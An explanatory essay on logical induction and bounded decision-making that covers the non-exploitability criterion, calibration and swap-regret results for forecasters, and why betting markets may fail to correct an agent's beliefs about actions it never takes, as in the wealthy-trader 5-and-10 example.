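# The gap between non-exploitable beliefs and good decisions for bounded agents

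## Beliefs tested by bets: what a logical inductor guarantees

A bounded agent must form beliefs and choose actions with limited time and computing power. Philosophers and economists have long had a standard for each task. Beliefs should be probabilities that nobody can turn into a sure profit by betting against them, and an action should have the highest expected utility of those available. In their classical form, both standards suit an agent that can compute anything. In 2016 a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley found a version of the first standard, called the logical induction criterion, that a computer program can meet. The criterion concerns only beliefs, and researchers studying how far it also secures good action have found both partial guarantees and outright failures.

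### Uncertainty about things one could work out

*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) opens with the example of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi. The digit has a definite value, but most people would give it about a one in ten chance of being a 7, and it is hard to say what is wrong with that. This is called logical uncertainty, because they know the rule that determines the digit but lack the resources to apply it. Uncertainty about an unseen coin toss is different, since no amount of thought will reveal how the coin fell.

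Ordinary probability theory does not allow logical uncertainty. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7", because a true conclusion follows from any premise. The laws of probability require a sentence to be at least as probable as any sentence that implies it, so a reasoner who obeys them must be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised this problem by 1950.

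Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability in the 1930s by arguing that a reasoner who breaks them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Suppose someone will buy or sell, at 40 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and offers the same price on tails. A bookmaker can buy both tickets for 80 cents and collect $1 however the coin lands.

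The test is far too severe for a bounded reasoner, because a bookmaker can exploit the reasoner by knowing just one logical fact that it doesn't. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) credits this point to the philosopher Ellery Eells. For example, a bookmaker who has computed the digit and found a 7 can pay the reasoner 10 cents for a ticket that is certain to return $1. Only a reasoner who knew every logical consequence of its beliefs would be safe.

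Logical induction still tests beliefs by betting, but the bookmaker must work out its bets in a reasonable amount of time and may risk only a limited sum. The reasoner fails the test only if the bookmaker can make an unlimited profit.

### The criterion

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the exact definitions. Time is divided into days, and a *deductive process* is a computable sequence of growing finite sets of sentences D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ …, where Dₙ contains the sentences established by day n. In the standard example, Dₙ holds every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The sentences can also describe non-mathematical facts, such as the bits of a webcam image, so that the same reasoner learns from both observation and proof. An agent's record of the rewards from its past actions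 can be included in the same way.

On each day n, the reasoner assigns every sentence φ a number Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1, which is both a probability and a price. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, and the reasoner must buy or sell shares at that price. If Pₙ(φ) = 0.1, anyone may buy or sell a share in φ for 10 cents that day.

A *trader* is a strategy for buying and selling at these prices. For each day n, it supplies a rule that turns the history of prices, up to and including that day's, into a finite list of purchases and sales. The amounts must vary continuously with the prices, so a trader cannot jump from buying to selling at an exact threshold and has to pass through smaller and smaller trades first. An efficient trader produces its rule in time that grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n⁵.

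The theory depends on restricting traders to continuous rules. The reasoner can price sentences about its own prices, including a sentence χ that is true exactly when its price today is below 50 cents. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying χ below 50 cents to selling it at 50 cents or above would profit at any price the reasoner set. If the trader's rule is continuous, there is some price between those where it buys and those where it sells at which it does nothing.

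It remains to say what it is to *exploit* the reasoner. On day n, consider every assignment of true and false to sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with Dₙ. These assignments are the worlds that proof and observation have not yet ruled out. In each such world W, a trader's cash and shares have some total worth. Writing Tᵢ for its trades on day i, collect all these values over all days:

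{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, …; W consistent with Dₙ }

The trader exploits the reasoner if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound, meaning that the trader's possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains are unlimited.

Suppose, for instance, that the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof appears on some day t, the trader risks at most 50 cents per share. From then on, it gains 50 cents a day forever. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is, and a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the deductive process contains "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world, and if the prices don't change, the trader can repeat the purchase forever.

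The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficient trader exploits the prices, given the deductive process. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion.

### How to compute such prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process, there is a program that satisfies the criterion. This is not obvious, because there are infinitely many efficient traders and each may react to the prices as soon as the reasoner sets them. The proof constructs a program that merges all the traders into a single pool and then chooses prices at which the pool cannot make money.

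The algorithm lists the traders by going through every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit. A program that doesn't produce valid trades within its limit trades nothing that day. The first trader joins the pool on day 1, the second on day 2, and so on. Each trader enters in many copies, one for each budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and the algorithm scales down each copy's trades so that it cannot lose more than its budget in any world not yet ruled out. The copy of trader number k with budget b receives the weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. These weights shrink fast enough that the whole pool can lose at most $2.

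The algorithm then looks for prices that leave the pool almost nothing to gain. Suppose a rule raises the price of whatever the pool would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, keeping every price between 0 and 1. The pool's trades vary continuously with the prices, so the adjusted prices do too, and by Brouwer's fixed point theorem there is a set of prices that the rule leaves unchanged. At those prices the pool buys only what costs $1 and sells only what costs $0, so it gains in no world. The algorithm searches through rational prices until it finds some close enough to these that the pool's gain on day n is at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars.

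The pool's total gain over all days therefore never exceeds $1. If an efficient trader exploited the prices, one of its budgeted copies would too. The pool holds a fixed fraction of that copy's trades and can lose at most $2 on everything else, so the pool's gains would also grow without limit. This contradicts the $1 limit, so no efficient trader exploits the prices.

The search is computable but far too slow to use in practice, and "Logical Induction" presents it as a theoretical ideal. It is useful because it shows that a computer program can satisfy the criterion, so anything provable from the criterion holds for some reasoner that could exist.

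### What the criterion implies

Most of the consequences have the same kind of proof, which shows that an efficient trader could make money if the prices lacked some good property. Four of the consequences matter for decisions.

The first concerns patterns among provable sentences. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ … be theorems that an efficient program can list in order, however long their proofs are. Then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1 as n grows. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but runs for an enormous time on large inputs, and there is no general proof that its output is always one of these. For large enough n, a logical inductor assigns high probability to "on input n the output is 0, 1 or 2" by day n, possibly long before the run on input n has finished. Otherwise a trader could buy each of these sentences while its price was low, wait for the deductive process to confirm it, and repeat this with the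 next.

When a sequence of sentences has no usable pattern, the prices approach the frequency with which the sentences are true. A sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, in the long run, a fraction p is true in every infinite selection that can be made efficiently, even by methods that make continuous use of the prices. For such a sequence, Pₙ(φₙ) approaches p. If very late digits of pi are hard to predict in this sense, a logical inductor will put about 10% on each claim that such a digit is a 7. The guarantee is weaker for sequences without a stable frequency. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences that come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, with each block either all true or all false. A forecaster who rightly gives each sentence 50% will look badly miscalibrated for long stretches. In general, they can prove that the average error goes to zero on rounds where the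 earlier outcomes become known before the next forecast is due, so the quality of the forecasts depends on feedback.

A logical inductor also has accurate beliefs about its own prices. If Pₙ(φₙ) lies clearly between two bounds a and b, then the price on day n of the sentence "Pₙ(φₙ) is between a and b" is close to 1, and if Pₙ(φₙ) lies clearly outside them, that price is close to 0. Near a or b, the inductor's beliefs about its price may not be precise enough to settle the question. For sentences like χ, each true exactly if its own price on day n is below some number p, the prices converge to p, and no efficient trader can tell on which side of p they will fall. This self-knowledge matters for action because the prices an agent uses to choose also give it information about what it will do.

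Finally, the prices yield expectations for quantities as well as probabilities for sentences. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, such as a suitably scaled utility, the expectation on day n is

Eₙ(X) = (1/n) × [Pₙ("X > 0") + Pₙ("X > 1/n") + … + Pₙ("X > (n−1)/n")].

With n = 4 and prices of 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 for the four sentences, the expectation is 2.4/4 = 0.6. These expectations converge, and in the long run the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations, as with ordinary averages.

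These guarantees hold only in the limit. A logical inductor still meets the criterion if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. Setting every price on day 23 to zero, for example, would give traders only a finite extra profit. There is also no general way to compute how long to wait. Suppose a program could calculate, for every theorem, the day after which the theorem's price stays within a given distance of $1. To find out whether an arbitrary sentence is provable, one could search for a proof while watching for a price that is still too low after the calculated day. One of these searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence converges to something below $1. The program could then be used to decide whether any sentence is provable, which no program can do. The criterion therefore gives no assurance about day 1,000 to an agent with one important choice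 to make that day.

### From prices to choices

An agent needs a decision rule to turn such beliefs into actions. A utility function gives each outcome a number that reflects how much the agent wants it. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of these numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability if the agent takes that action. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility.

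The phrase "if the agent takes that action" has two standard readings. *Evidential decision theory* takes it as a condition on one's beliefs. The *conditional expectation* of utility U given action a is the average of U over only those possibilities in which the agent does a:

E(U | a) = E(U, counted as 0 where the agent does not do a) / P(the agent does a).

Under *evidential decision theory*, an action is good if learning that you had taken it would be good news. Under *causal decision theory*, an action's value depends on what taking it would bring about, and the probability of everything it cannot influence is held fixed. Suppose a man who does not know whether he is ill is considering going to the doctor. He knows only that people who go are less healthy on average than people who stay at home. Going would be bad news about his health, though it would not make him ill. Given only this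 information, the bad news counts against the visit under the evidential theory but not under the causal theory.

A logical inductor fits the evidential rule most directly. As in ordinary probability theory, the probability of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, provided the price of ψ is above zero. For any fixed ψ consistent with the deductive process, these conditional prices also form a logical inductor, with ψ added to the established sentences. A causal agent also needs an account of what its action can influence.

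An agent that ranks its actions by expectations of this kind is a *logical-inductor agent*. There is some reason for optimism about such an agent, because John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supported expected utility theory with an argument much like the Dutch book argument for probability. A workable version of probability theory might therefore lead to a workable version of expected utility theory. But the criterion constrains only prices, not choices, and Garrabrant and colleagues list among their algorithm's drawbacks that it makes no decisions, even about what to think about. This leaves open whether an agent that maximises expected utility using such beliefs acts well.

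## When good forecasts are enough: outcomes that do not depend on the choice

Whether it rains does not depend on who carries an umbrella, and everyone can see afterwards whether it rained. An agent therefore learns how well each of its options would have turned out, including those it rejected. In such cases good forecasts lead to good decisions, in a sense that a short proof makes precise.

### Why calibrated forecasts leave no regret

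Each morning t, a forecaster announces a probability pₜ of rain. The agent takes it at face value and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. In the evening it sees yₜ, which is 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not. Let the utility u(a, y) of action a lie between 0 and 1. At probability p, the action's expected utility is

u(a, p) = p × u(a, 1) + (1 − p) × u(a, 0),

which is a straight line in p.

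A forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, on 80% of the days with an 80% forecast, and so on. The proof needs only that the average forecast equals the fraction of days with rain on the days when the agent chose action *a*. Calibration implies this weaker condition if the agent always responds to the same forecast with the same action.

Let b be any other action. On each day when the agent chose a, u(a, pₜ) was at least u(b, pₜ). Both utilities are linear in the forecast, so the same inequality holds at the average forecast p̄ for those days, and u(a, p̄) ≥ u(b, p̄). Since p̄ is also the fraction of those days with rain, u(a, p̄) is the average utility that the agent received, and u(b, p̄) is what b would have given it on the same days. The agent would therefore have gained nothing by playing b whenever it played a. An agent's *swap regret* is the most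 it could have gained by replacing its actions in this way, and here it is zero.

If the forecasts are slightly off, the regret is small. Let β be the gap between the number of rainy days the forecasts implied and the number that occurred, on days when the agent chose a. The advantage of b over a is linear with a slope of at most 2, so the regret on those days is at most 2β. *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues, 2026) credits a general form of this bound to Noarov and colleagues.

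Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, give an example with umbrellas. The agent gets 1 for carrying an umbrella on a rainy day or leaving it at home on a dry one, and 0 otherwise, so it carries the umbrella when the forecast chance of rain is above 50%. Suppose the forecast is 80% on 50 days and 20% on another 50, and it rains on 40 of the first group and 10 of the second. The agent is right on 80 days. If it had left the umbrella at home on the 50 days with an 80% forecast, it would have been right on 10 of them instead of 40.

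Suppose it rains on 30 of the 50 days with a 20% forecast. Leaving the umbrella at home is right on 20 of the 50 days, and carrying it would have been right on the other 30, so the agent's swap regret is 10. The forecasts implied 10 rainy days, so β is 20 and the bound is 40.

The weaker condition protects only the agent whose actions define it. Suppose the forecaster replaces its fifty 80% forecasts with 70% on 25 days and 90% on the other 25, and it rains on 20 days in each group. The average forecast is still right, and the umbrella carrier loses nothing. But a concert organiser who cancels only when the chance of rain is above 85% will cancel on all the 90% days, even though it rained on only 80% of them and the concerts should have gone ahead. To protect every agent, each forecast value must match how often it rains on the days with that forecast. Forecasts are perfectly calibrated if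 and only if no decision-maker who trusts them has swap regret, a result that Bairaktari and colleagues credit to Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra.

An agent can have no swap regret and still know very little. It rained on 50 of the 100 days in the original example, so a forecaster who gave a 50% chance of rain every day would also have been calibrated. The agent would then have been right on 50 days rather than 80.

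### The same argument with traders

A logical-inductor agent gets its forecast from the price of "it rains on day n". Consider a trader that buys one share in rain each day the agent leaves its umbrella at home. In the bad case above, the trader pays 20 cents on each of 50 days and collects $1 on 30 of them, for a profit of $20, which is β in dollars. If the forecasts had been too high instead, a trader selling shares on the same days would have profited. The agent's regret on those days is therefore at most twice what one of these two traders earns. If the regret kept growing in proportion to the number of days, so would a trader's gains.

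A daily weather record gives a logical inductor the timely feedback it needs for its average error to go to zero. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for any infinite selection of days that an efficient trader can make, including selections based on current prices or on a pattern such as a falling barometer. A logical inductor therefore cannot keep giving a forecast of 50% when the barometer predicts rain.

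The agent switches its choice abruptly at 50 cents, but a trader's purchases must vary continuously with the price. The trader can approximate the switch with a ramp, for example by buying nothing at 50 cents, half a share at 50.5 cents and a full share from 51 cents upwards. It can make the ramp narrower, but it will always bet very little at some prices just above 50 cents, so errors at those prices go almost untested.

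This usually matters little, because near 50% the two actions have almost the same expected utility. It matters a great deal if the outcome depends on which side of 50 cents the price falls. Suppose the agent must guess each day whether a sentence like χ is true, where the sentence is true if its own price that day is below 50 cents. The agent guesses "false" when the price is below 50 cents, which makes the sentence true, and "true" when the price is above, which makes it false. The agent is therefore wrong every time, even though no efficient trader can exploit the prices and a coin toss would be right half the time.

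An opponent, unlike the weather, may respond to a forecast. If the forecast is deterministic, an opponent who can compute it can arrange the opposite outcome. David Oakes showed in 1985 that no deterministic forecaster is calibrated on every sequence of outcomes. One solution is to randomise the forecast, so that the opponent has to act before learning which forecast was drawn. Another is to use only tests that vary continuously with the forecast, as logical induction does.

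Statisticians call the second approach *smooth calibration*. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, define the smooth calibration error as the largest value of

f(p₁)(y₁ − p₁) + f(p₂)(y₂ − p₂) + … + f(p_T)(y_T − p_T)

over all functions f that stay between −1 and 1 and never change faster than p itself. They illustrate its advantage with a forecaster who announces 50% every day when it rains on exactly half the days. The ordinary calibration error, which adds up the errors at each forecast value separately, is zero. If the forecaster changes each forecast by a tiny, different amount, every day has a forecast value of its own and the ordinary error jumps to the order of T, the number of days. The smooth error stays small.

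This robustness comes with some regret near ties. According to *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025), an average smooth error of ε often guarantees only a regret of order √ε, and only if the agent also responds smoothly, for example by adding random noise to the forecast before acting. With noise of size w, the agent sometimes takes the wrong action when the forecast is within w of a tie, which adds about w to its regret. The probability of each action still changes with the forecast at a rate of about 1/w, so forecast errors can add another ε/w. The total is smallest when w is about √ε, so an error of 0.01 may mean a regret of around 0.1.

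Bairaktari and colleagues suggest that agents round forecasts before acting on them. Rounding groups days with almost equal forecasts, so that each group has enough outcomes to show whether the forecasts were right. They give a measure of calibration error that bounds the swap regret of agents who round in a slightly modified way. This measure can be estimated from a small sample at a nearly optimal rate.

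### Players who forecast each other

The umbrella argument also applies to games. In *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, Foster and Vohra (1997) consider two players who meet repeatedly. In each round, each player forecasts the other's move and plays the best response to that forecast. The result involves a *correlated equilibrium*, a way of drawing pairs of moves at random. If an umpire drew a pair this way and told each player only their own move, neither could gain by playing something else.

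Foster and Vohra prove that if both players' forecasts are calibrated, and each player best-responds to its forecasts and breaks ties by a fixed rule, the frequencies of the pairs of moves approach the set of correlated equilibria. On the rounds when a player chose *a*, the opponent's actual moves match the average forecast, and *a* is a best response to that average. The player therefore could not have gained by switching to another move on all those rounds. When this is true of both players, the frequencies are a correlated equilibrium by definition.

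A game of matching pennies shows why the tie-breaking rule must be the same in every round. The first player wins if the two coins match, and the second wins if they differ. In every round, each player forecasts a 50% chance that the other will play heads, which makes heads and tails equally good choices. Both break the tie by playing heads in even rounds and tails in odd ones. Their forecasts are calibrated, since each plays heads half the time. But the coins always match, so the second player loses every round. In the rounds when the second player plays heads, the first player plays heads every time, not half the time as forecast.

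Foster and Vohra also give a randomised method that keeps a player's forecasts calibrated whatever the opponent does, so neither player needs to assume the other is rational. However, each player considers only whether a different move would have done better against the opponent's actual moves, and ignores how the opponent might have reacted in later rounds.

### One forecast for every decision-maker

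A public forecaster does not know who will use its forecasts or what they want. Researchers have therefore asked how small every user's regret can be at the same time, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. They measure how the total error grows with the number of rounds T. Ignoring constant factors, the average error after 10,000 rounds is 1% if the total grows like √T and nearly 5% if it grows like T^(2/3).

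Calibration is slow to achieve. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) explains where the classical rate of T^(2/3) comes from. A forecaster who uses only m different values accumulates an error of about √(mT) from chance and about T/m from rounding, and the two balance when m is about T^(1/3). Dagan and colleagues improved on this rate in 2025 without giving an explicit exponent. Dai and Fishelson gave the first explicit improvement, T^0.66294, in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (2026). Dagan and colleagues also proved that no method can do better than T^0.54389. For smooth calibration, Ji and Gu proved in November 2026 that the known rate of √T is the best possible.

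A forecaster can support good decisions without solving this harder problem first. *U-Calibration* (2023), by Kleinberg and colleagues, gives a method for forecasting yes-or-no events under which no user, whatever their utilities, falls more than about √T behind the best single action repeated every day. It also shows that a forecaster cannot achieve this by optimising one standard score, such as squared error. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024), by Hu and Wu, gives a method that keeps every user's swap regret, a more demanding measure, to about √(T log T). This is below the T^0.54389 barrier for calibration error because calibration error adds up the errors at all forecast values, whereas someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella loses only from errors that put a forecast on the wrong side of their threshold.

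With three possible outcomes, such as dry, rain and snow, a forecast is a point in a plane, and the forecasts for which a given action is best form a polygon. Rivkin and colleagues divide the polygons of a user with k actions into triangles, whose number grows in proportion to k. Their forecaster keeps its errors small on every possible triangle, so it works without information about any user's polygons. Every user's swap regret is then about √(kT), up to a logarithmic factor. This nearly matches the best guarantee for a single agent that knows its own utilities and learns for itself. The previous method guaranteed regret of about k × T^(5/8) and took exponential time.

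The comparison so far has been with rules that use only the forecast. *Omniprediction* sets a higher standard by requiring that users who act on the forecast do about as well as if they had followed the best of a set of rival predictors, which may use other information such as a barometer reading. Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026) prove in *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* that no forecaster can achieve this for every user, even with only two rivals. For any forecaster, some sequence of readings and outcomes leaves some user with an expected regret of at least T/12.

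In their construction, coin tosses decide the weather, and the adversary picks each reading so that, in hindsight, some threshold separates a rival's predictions on rainy days from those on dry days. A user with that threshold would have been right every day by following the rival, even though nobody could have predicted the tosses. The second rival's predictions are shifted by 1/4, which prevents the forecaster from copying the first rival.

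The impossibility depends on both an adversary and users whose decisions change abruptly at arbitrary thresholds. Liu and colleagues show that a regret of about T^(1/3) is achievable, and optimal, for a large class of users. This class includes everyone whose loss is the squared error or another score that rewards honest forecasts and varies smoothly with them. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) reports that when the data are independent samples, one predictor can serve all these users, including those with abrupt thresholds, at nearly the best rate possible for a single user.

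### What the agent must be able to see

These results rest on two assumptions. First, the agent sees the outcome whatever it does, and can calculate from it the utility each untaken action would have produced. Without this, nobody could settle the trader's bets on the days when they matter. Second, the agent's choice does not affect the outcome. The proof relies on this when it assumes that the rain on days when the agent chose a would have been the same had it chosen b.

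An agent that sees only the reward of the action it took violates the assumption about observation. So does a player who never finds out how an opponent would have answered a different move, and an agent that relies on proofs about what it would get from an action it never takes. An agent deciding what to compute similarly does not see what a skipped calculation would have shown. An agent that sometimes tries every action recovers some of the missing observations.

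The assumption that the agent's choice does not affect the outcome fails when a predictor rewards or punishes the agent according to a forecast of its choice. It also fails when the agent's reward depends on what it would have done had it learned something else. Markets that help to choose between policies violate this assumption too, because the chosen policy changes the outcome. They also violate the assumption that the results of every option are observed, because traders never see the results of the rejected policies.

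## Why bets do not correct beliefs about untaken actions

Someone who takes one job and turns down another never learns how the second would have gone. An agent in this position still needs a belief about the option it rejects. A logical inductor provides one, but the betting that keeps its other beliefs accurate may never correct an error in this one.

### An agent that compares conditional expectations

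On each day n, an agent chooses an action Aₙ and receives a utility Uₙ between 0 and 1. The simplest logical-inductor agent uses the day's prices to calculate the conditional expectation Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = a) for each available action a, then takes the action with the highest expectation. The inductor also prices sentences about the agent, such as "Aₙ = a", whose truth depends on that day's prices. This circularity is harmless, because a logical inductor can price sentences about its own prices.

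The rule is a natural starting point because it needs only the prices. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* also supports it by arguing that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against any agent whose expectations about what an action would lead to differ from its expectations conditional on taking that action. But bets on the results of an action pay out only if the agent takes it, so they don't correct beliefs about an action that the agent is certain to avoid.

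### How to build a called-off bet

A trader who thinks a conditional expectation is wrong can bet against it with a called-off bet, which pays according to the outcome if the condition holds and returns everyone's money if it doesn't. A logical inductor's market has only ordinary shares, but a trader can combine two of them to get the same effect.

Suppose a share in "φ and ψ" costs 4 cents and a share in ψ costs 10 cents, so that the probability of φ given ψ is 0.4. The trader buys one share in "φ and ψ" and sells 0.4 of a share in ψ. The purchase costs 4 cents and the sale brings in 4 cents, so the trader pays nothing overall. If ψ is false, both kinds of share are worthless and the trader gains exactly zero. If ψ and φ are both true, the trader collects $1 and owes 40 cents, for a gain of 60 cents. If ψ is true and φ is false, it loses 40 cents. At a conditional price of c, and counting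 a true sentence as 1 and a false one as 0, the gain is

ψ × (φ − c).

Bets on utility work the same way. Let V be the agent's utility if it takes action a, and 0 if it does anything else. A trader can assemble a share that pays V dollars, to within 1/n, from shares in the sentences "V > 0", "V > 1/n" and so on. The trader buys one such assembled share and sells c shares in "Aₙ = a", where c is the conditional expectation Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = a). This again costs nothing, and it yields Uₙ − c if the agent takes a and exactly zero otherwise. We call this combination a contract on a, with price c. Traders buy contracts if they think c is too low and sell them if they think it is too high.

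The bet is called off only once the deductive process has established that the agent did something else. Until then, the agent takes a in some of the remaining worlds, and a trader's budget must cover what it would lose in those worlds.

### The wealthy trader

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, applied this to an agent that must take either $5 or $10. Taking $5 gives a utility of 0.5, and taking $10 gives a utility of 1. The agent takes $5 if Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) is greater than Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10), and takes $10 otherwise. Garrabrant describes a logical inductor with which the agent settles on $5 instead of learning to take $10.

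This inductor works like the standard algorithm, except that one trader starts with most of the money. That trader keeps the price of contracts on 5 near 50 cents by buying below that price and selling above it. It also keeps the price of contracts on 10 near zero by selling them to anyone who offers more.

If the wealthy trader has $300, for example, the pool of all traders can lose at most $302 in the new algorithm, compared with $2 in the standard one. This limit is still fixed, so the proof that no efficient trader exploits the prices still holds, and the new algorithm meets the criterion as fully as the standard one.

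The other traders cannot become rich enough to matter. The algorithm keeps the whole pool's gains below $1, so the others can gain at most $1 plus whatever the wealthy trader loses. If the wealthy trader loses nothing, their combined funds never exceed $3, however well they predict the weather or the digits of pi, because any further winnings come from each other. Suppose they have the full $3 from the start.

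The algorithm sets prices at which the traders' purchases and sales almost cancel out, so in effect the traders deal with each other. When they trade, the deductive process has not yet established what the agent will do or what 10 would pay. A trader who buys a contract on 10 for 1 cent therefore risks that cent, in case the agent takes 10 and gets nothing, while the seller risks 99 cents. The rivals can afford 300 of these contracts, and the wealthy trader has the $297 needed to cover them, so the price stays at 1 cent.

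| Day | What the rivals do | Agent takes | Result of the bets | Wealthy trader has | Rivals have |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buy 300 contracts on 10 at 1 cent | 5 | Bets off | $300.00 | $3.00 |
| 2 | Sell 5 contracts on 5 at 49 cents | 5 | Each pays 50 cents | $300.05 | $2.95 |
| 3 | Buy 295 contracts on 10 at 1 cent | 5 | Bets off | $300.05 | $2.95 |

On day 1 the rivals are right that taking 10 would pay $1 per contract, but the agent compares 50 cents for 5 with 1 cent for 10 and takes 5. By the next morning the deductive process contains the agent's choice and its utility. The agent does not take 10 on day 1 in any remaining world, so the wealthy trader has its full $300 available again. Garrabrant assumes that this information always arrives by the following day. If it takes longer, the trader can bet only on days that are far enough apart, and the agent makes the same mistake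 on those days.

On day 2 the rivals bet to make 5 look worse. The agent takes 5, so these bets are settled and the rivals lose 5 cents. The wealthy trader has to be right about 5 because bets about 5 are settled every day, but no one can profit from its error about 10 because the agent doesn't take 10.

The rivals' other options are no better. Shares in "the agent takes 10" and in "the agent takes 10 and gets a utility of 1" are both worthless by the next day. Rivals can profit by selling shares in "the agent takes 10" at any price above zero, but this only makes the prices a better forecast of the agent's choice and doesn't correct the value assigned to taking 10.

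The rivals could profit only by changing what the agent does. If they pushed the price of contracts on 10 above 50 cents for a single day, the agent would take 10 and every contract would pay $1. But at 50 cents, the buyer and seller of a contract risk the same amount, so the rivals would need about as much money as the wealthy trader. Any trader with clearly more money than all the others combined can therefore keep the agent at 5. If its lead is small, though, it can hold the price only slightly below 50 cents.

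The agent loses half a unit of utility every day, or n/2 after n days, and no trader gains from this. The loss can be larger. If the choice is between $5 and $1,000, with utility equal to the amount divided by 1,000, the trader must keep the price of contracts on the $1,000 option below half a cent. At 0.4 cents the rivals could buy 750 contracts, which the trader could cover with $747. The trader needs more money than before, but the criterion allows any finite sum.

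Overestimates don't last the way underestimates can. Suppose a wealthy trader keeps the estimated value of taking 5 at 0.9 and of taking 10 at 0.8. The agent takes 5 and gets 0.5, so the trader loses 40 cents on each contract it bought on 5. Once the trader runs out of money, the estimate for 5 falls to 0.5 and the agent switches to 10. The overestimate is corrected because it leads the agent to take the action and observe the payoff, which may never happen with an action the agent underrates.

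### Actions that the agent takes only rarely

An agent that occasionally takes 10 because of noise can still badly misjudge the utility of taking it, partly because calculating a conditional expectation involves dividing by the probability of the action. If the price of "Aₙ = 10" is 0.001, the correct price for V, the agent's utility counted only if it takes 10, is also 0.001. If V is priced at 0.0005 instead, an error of a twentieth of a cent, the conditional expectation is 0.5 instead of 1. If the agent took 10 half the time, the same error would lower the conditional expectation only to 0.999.

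In the wealthy trader's market, this probability falls to zero. The agent always takes 5, so the sentences "A₁ = 5", "A₂ = 5" and so on are theorems that an efficient program can list, and the inductor comes to assign them probabilities near 1. The prices of "Aₙ = 10" and V both correctly fall to zero, but the agent uses their ratio, which can still be anything between 0 and 1.

Rare actions also give traders few chances to profit. A trader that buys one contract on 10 each day at 50 cents gains 50 cents each time the agent takes 10, so its expected total gain is 50 cents times the sum of the daily probabilities that the agent takes 10. If the probability on day n is 1/n², the sum never exceeds 1.65, and the trader's expected total gain is less than 83 cents. If the probability is 1/n, the sum grows without limit, but so slowly that the agent takes 10 an average of only about 14 times in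 the first million days.

The criterion rules out only unlimited gains, so a trader can correct the price of an action only if the agent takes that action infinitely often. The trader cannot make up for too few occasions by betting more on each, because its possible losses must stay within a fixed limit until the bets settle.

### Why the theorem on conditioning does not help

By the theorem on conditioning, a logical inductor's prices given a fixed sentence also form a logical inductor, but this does not guarantee good beliefs about what happens if the agent takes 10.

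But the theorem requires the fixed sentence to be consistent with the deductive process. From day 2, the process contains the fact that the agent took 5, so no world is consistent with both the process and "A₁ = 10". Traders can make unlimited gains only in worlds that are still possible, so any prices would pass a test that assumed "A₁ = 10".

Another limitation is that the theorem concerns prices under one fixed condition on later and later days, while the agent needs a price under a new condition each day, such as "Aₙ = 10" on day n. The criterion allows any prices at all on a finite number of days, and each condition matters to the agent on only one day, so the agent has already made its choice by the time the theorem could constrain the prices.

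### Using proofs, or paying the other side

The agent could detect the wealthy trader's error by reasoning. Utility is by definition the amount divided by 10, so "if Aₙ = 10, then Uₙ = 1" has a very short proof. In a comment on Garrabrant's post, the researcher Sam Eisenstat pointed out that an inductor would solve this instance of the problem if it gave probability 1 to everything already proved and its prices obeyed the rules for "and", "or" and "not" every day instead of only in the limit. "The agent takes 10 and gets a utility of 1" would then have the same price as "the agent takes 10". As long as that price is above zero, the conditional expectation of utility is 1, however unlikely the agent is to take 10.

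Eisenstat did not regard this as a general solution. The choice between 5 and 10 is a simplified model of harder decisions, in which the agent lacks the computing power to prove what each action would lead to and must generalise from experience. If the reward for taking 10 depended on the output of a program too long to run, the agent would have no proof to constrain its beliefs about the reward and could learn it only by taking 10. He thought such cases would need new ideas.

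Another commenter, William_S, asked whether the wealthy trader represents the basic difficulty or just one way to fail. Eisenstat answered that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often have to reason about something like the worst case. He expected problems found this way to correspond to real problems in superintelligent agents, but called this a difficult question. Garrabrant's argument shows that the criterion permits the failure, but not how common it would be among logical inductors that weren't designed to fail.

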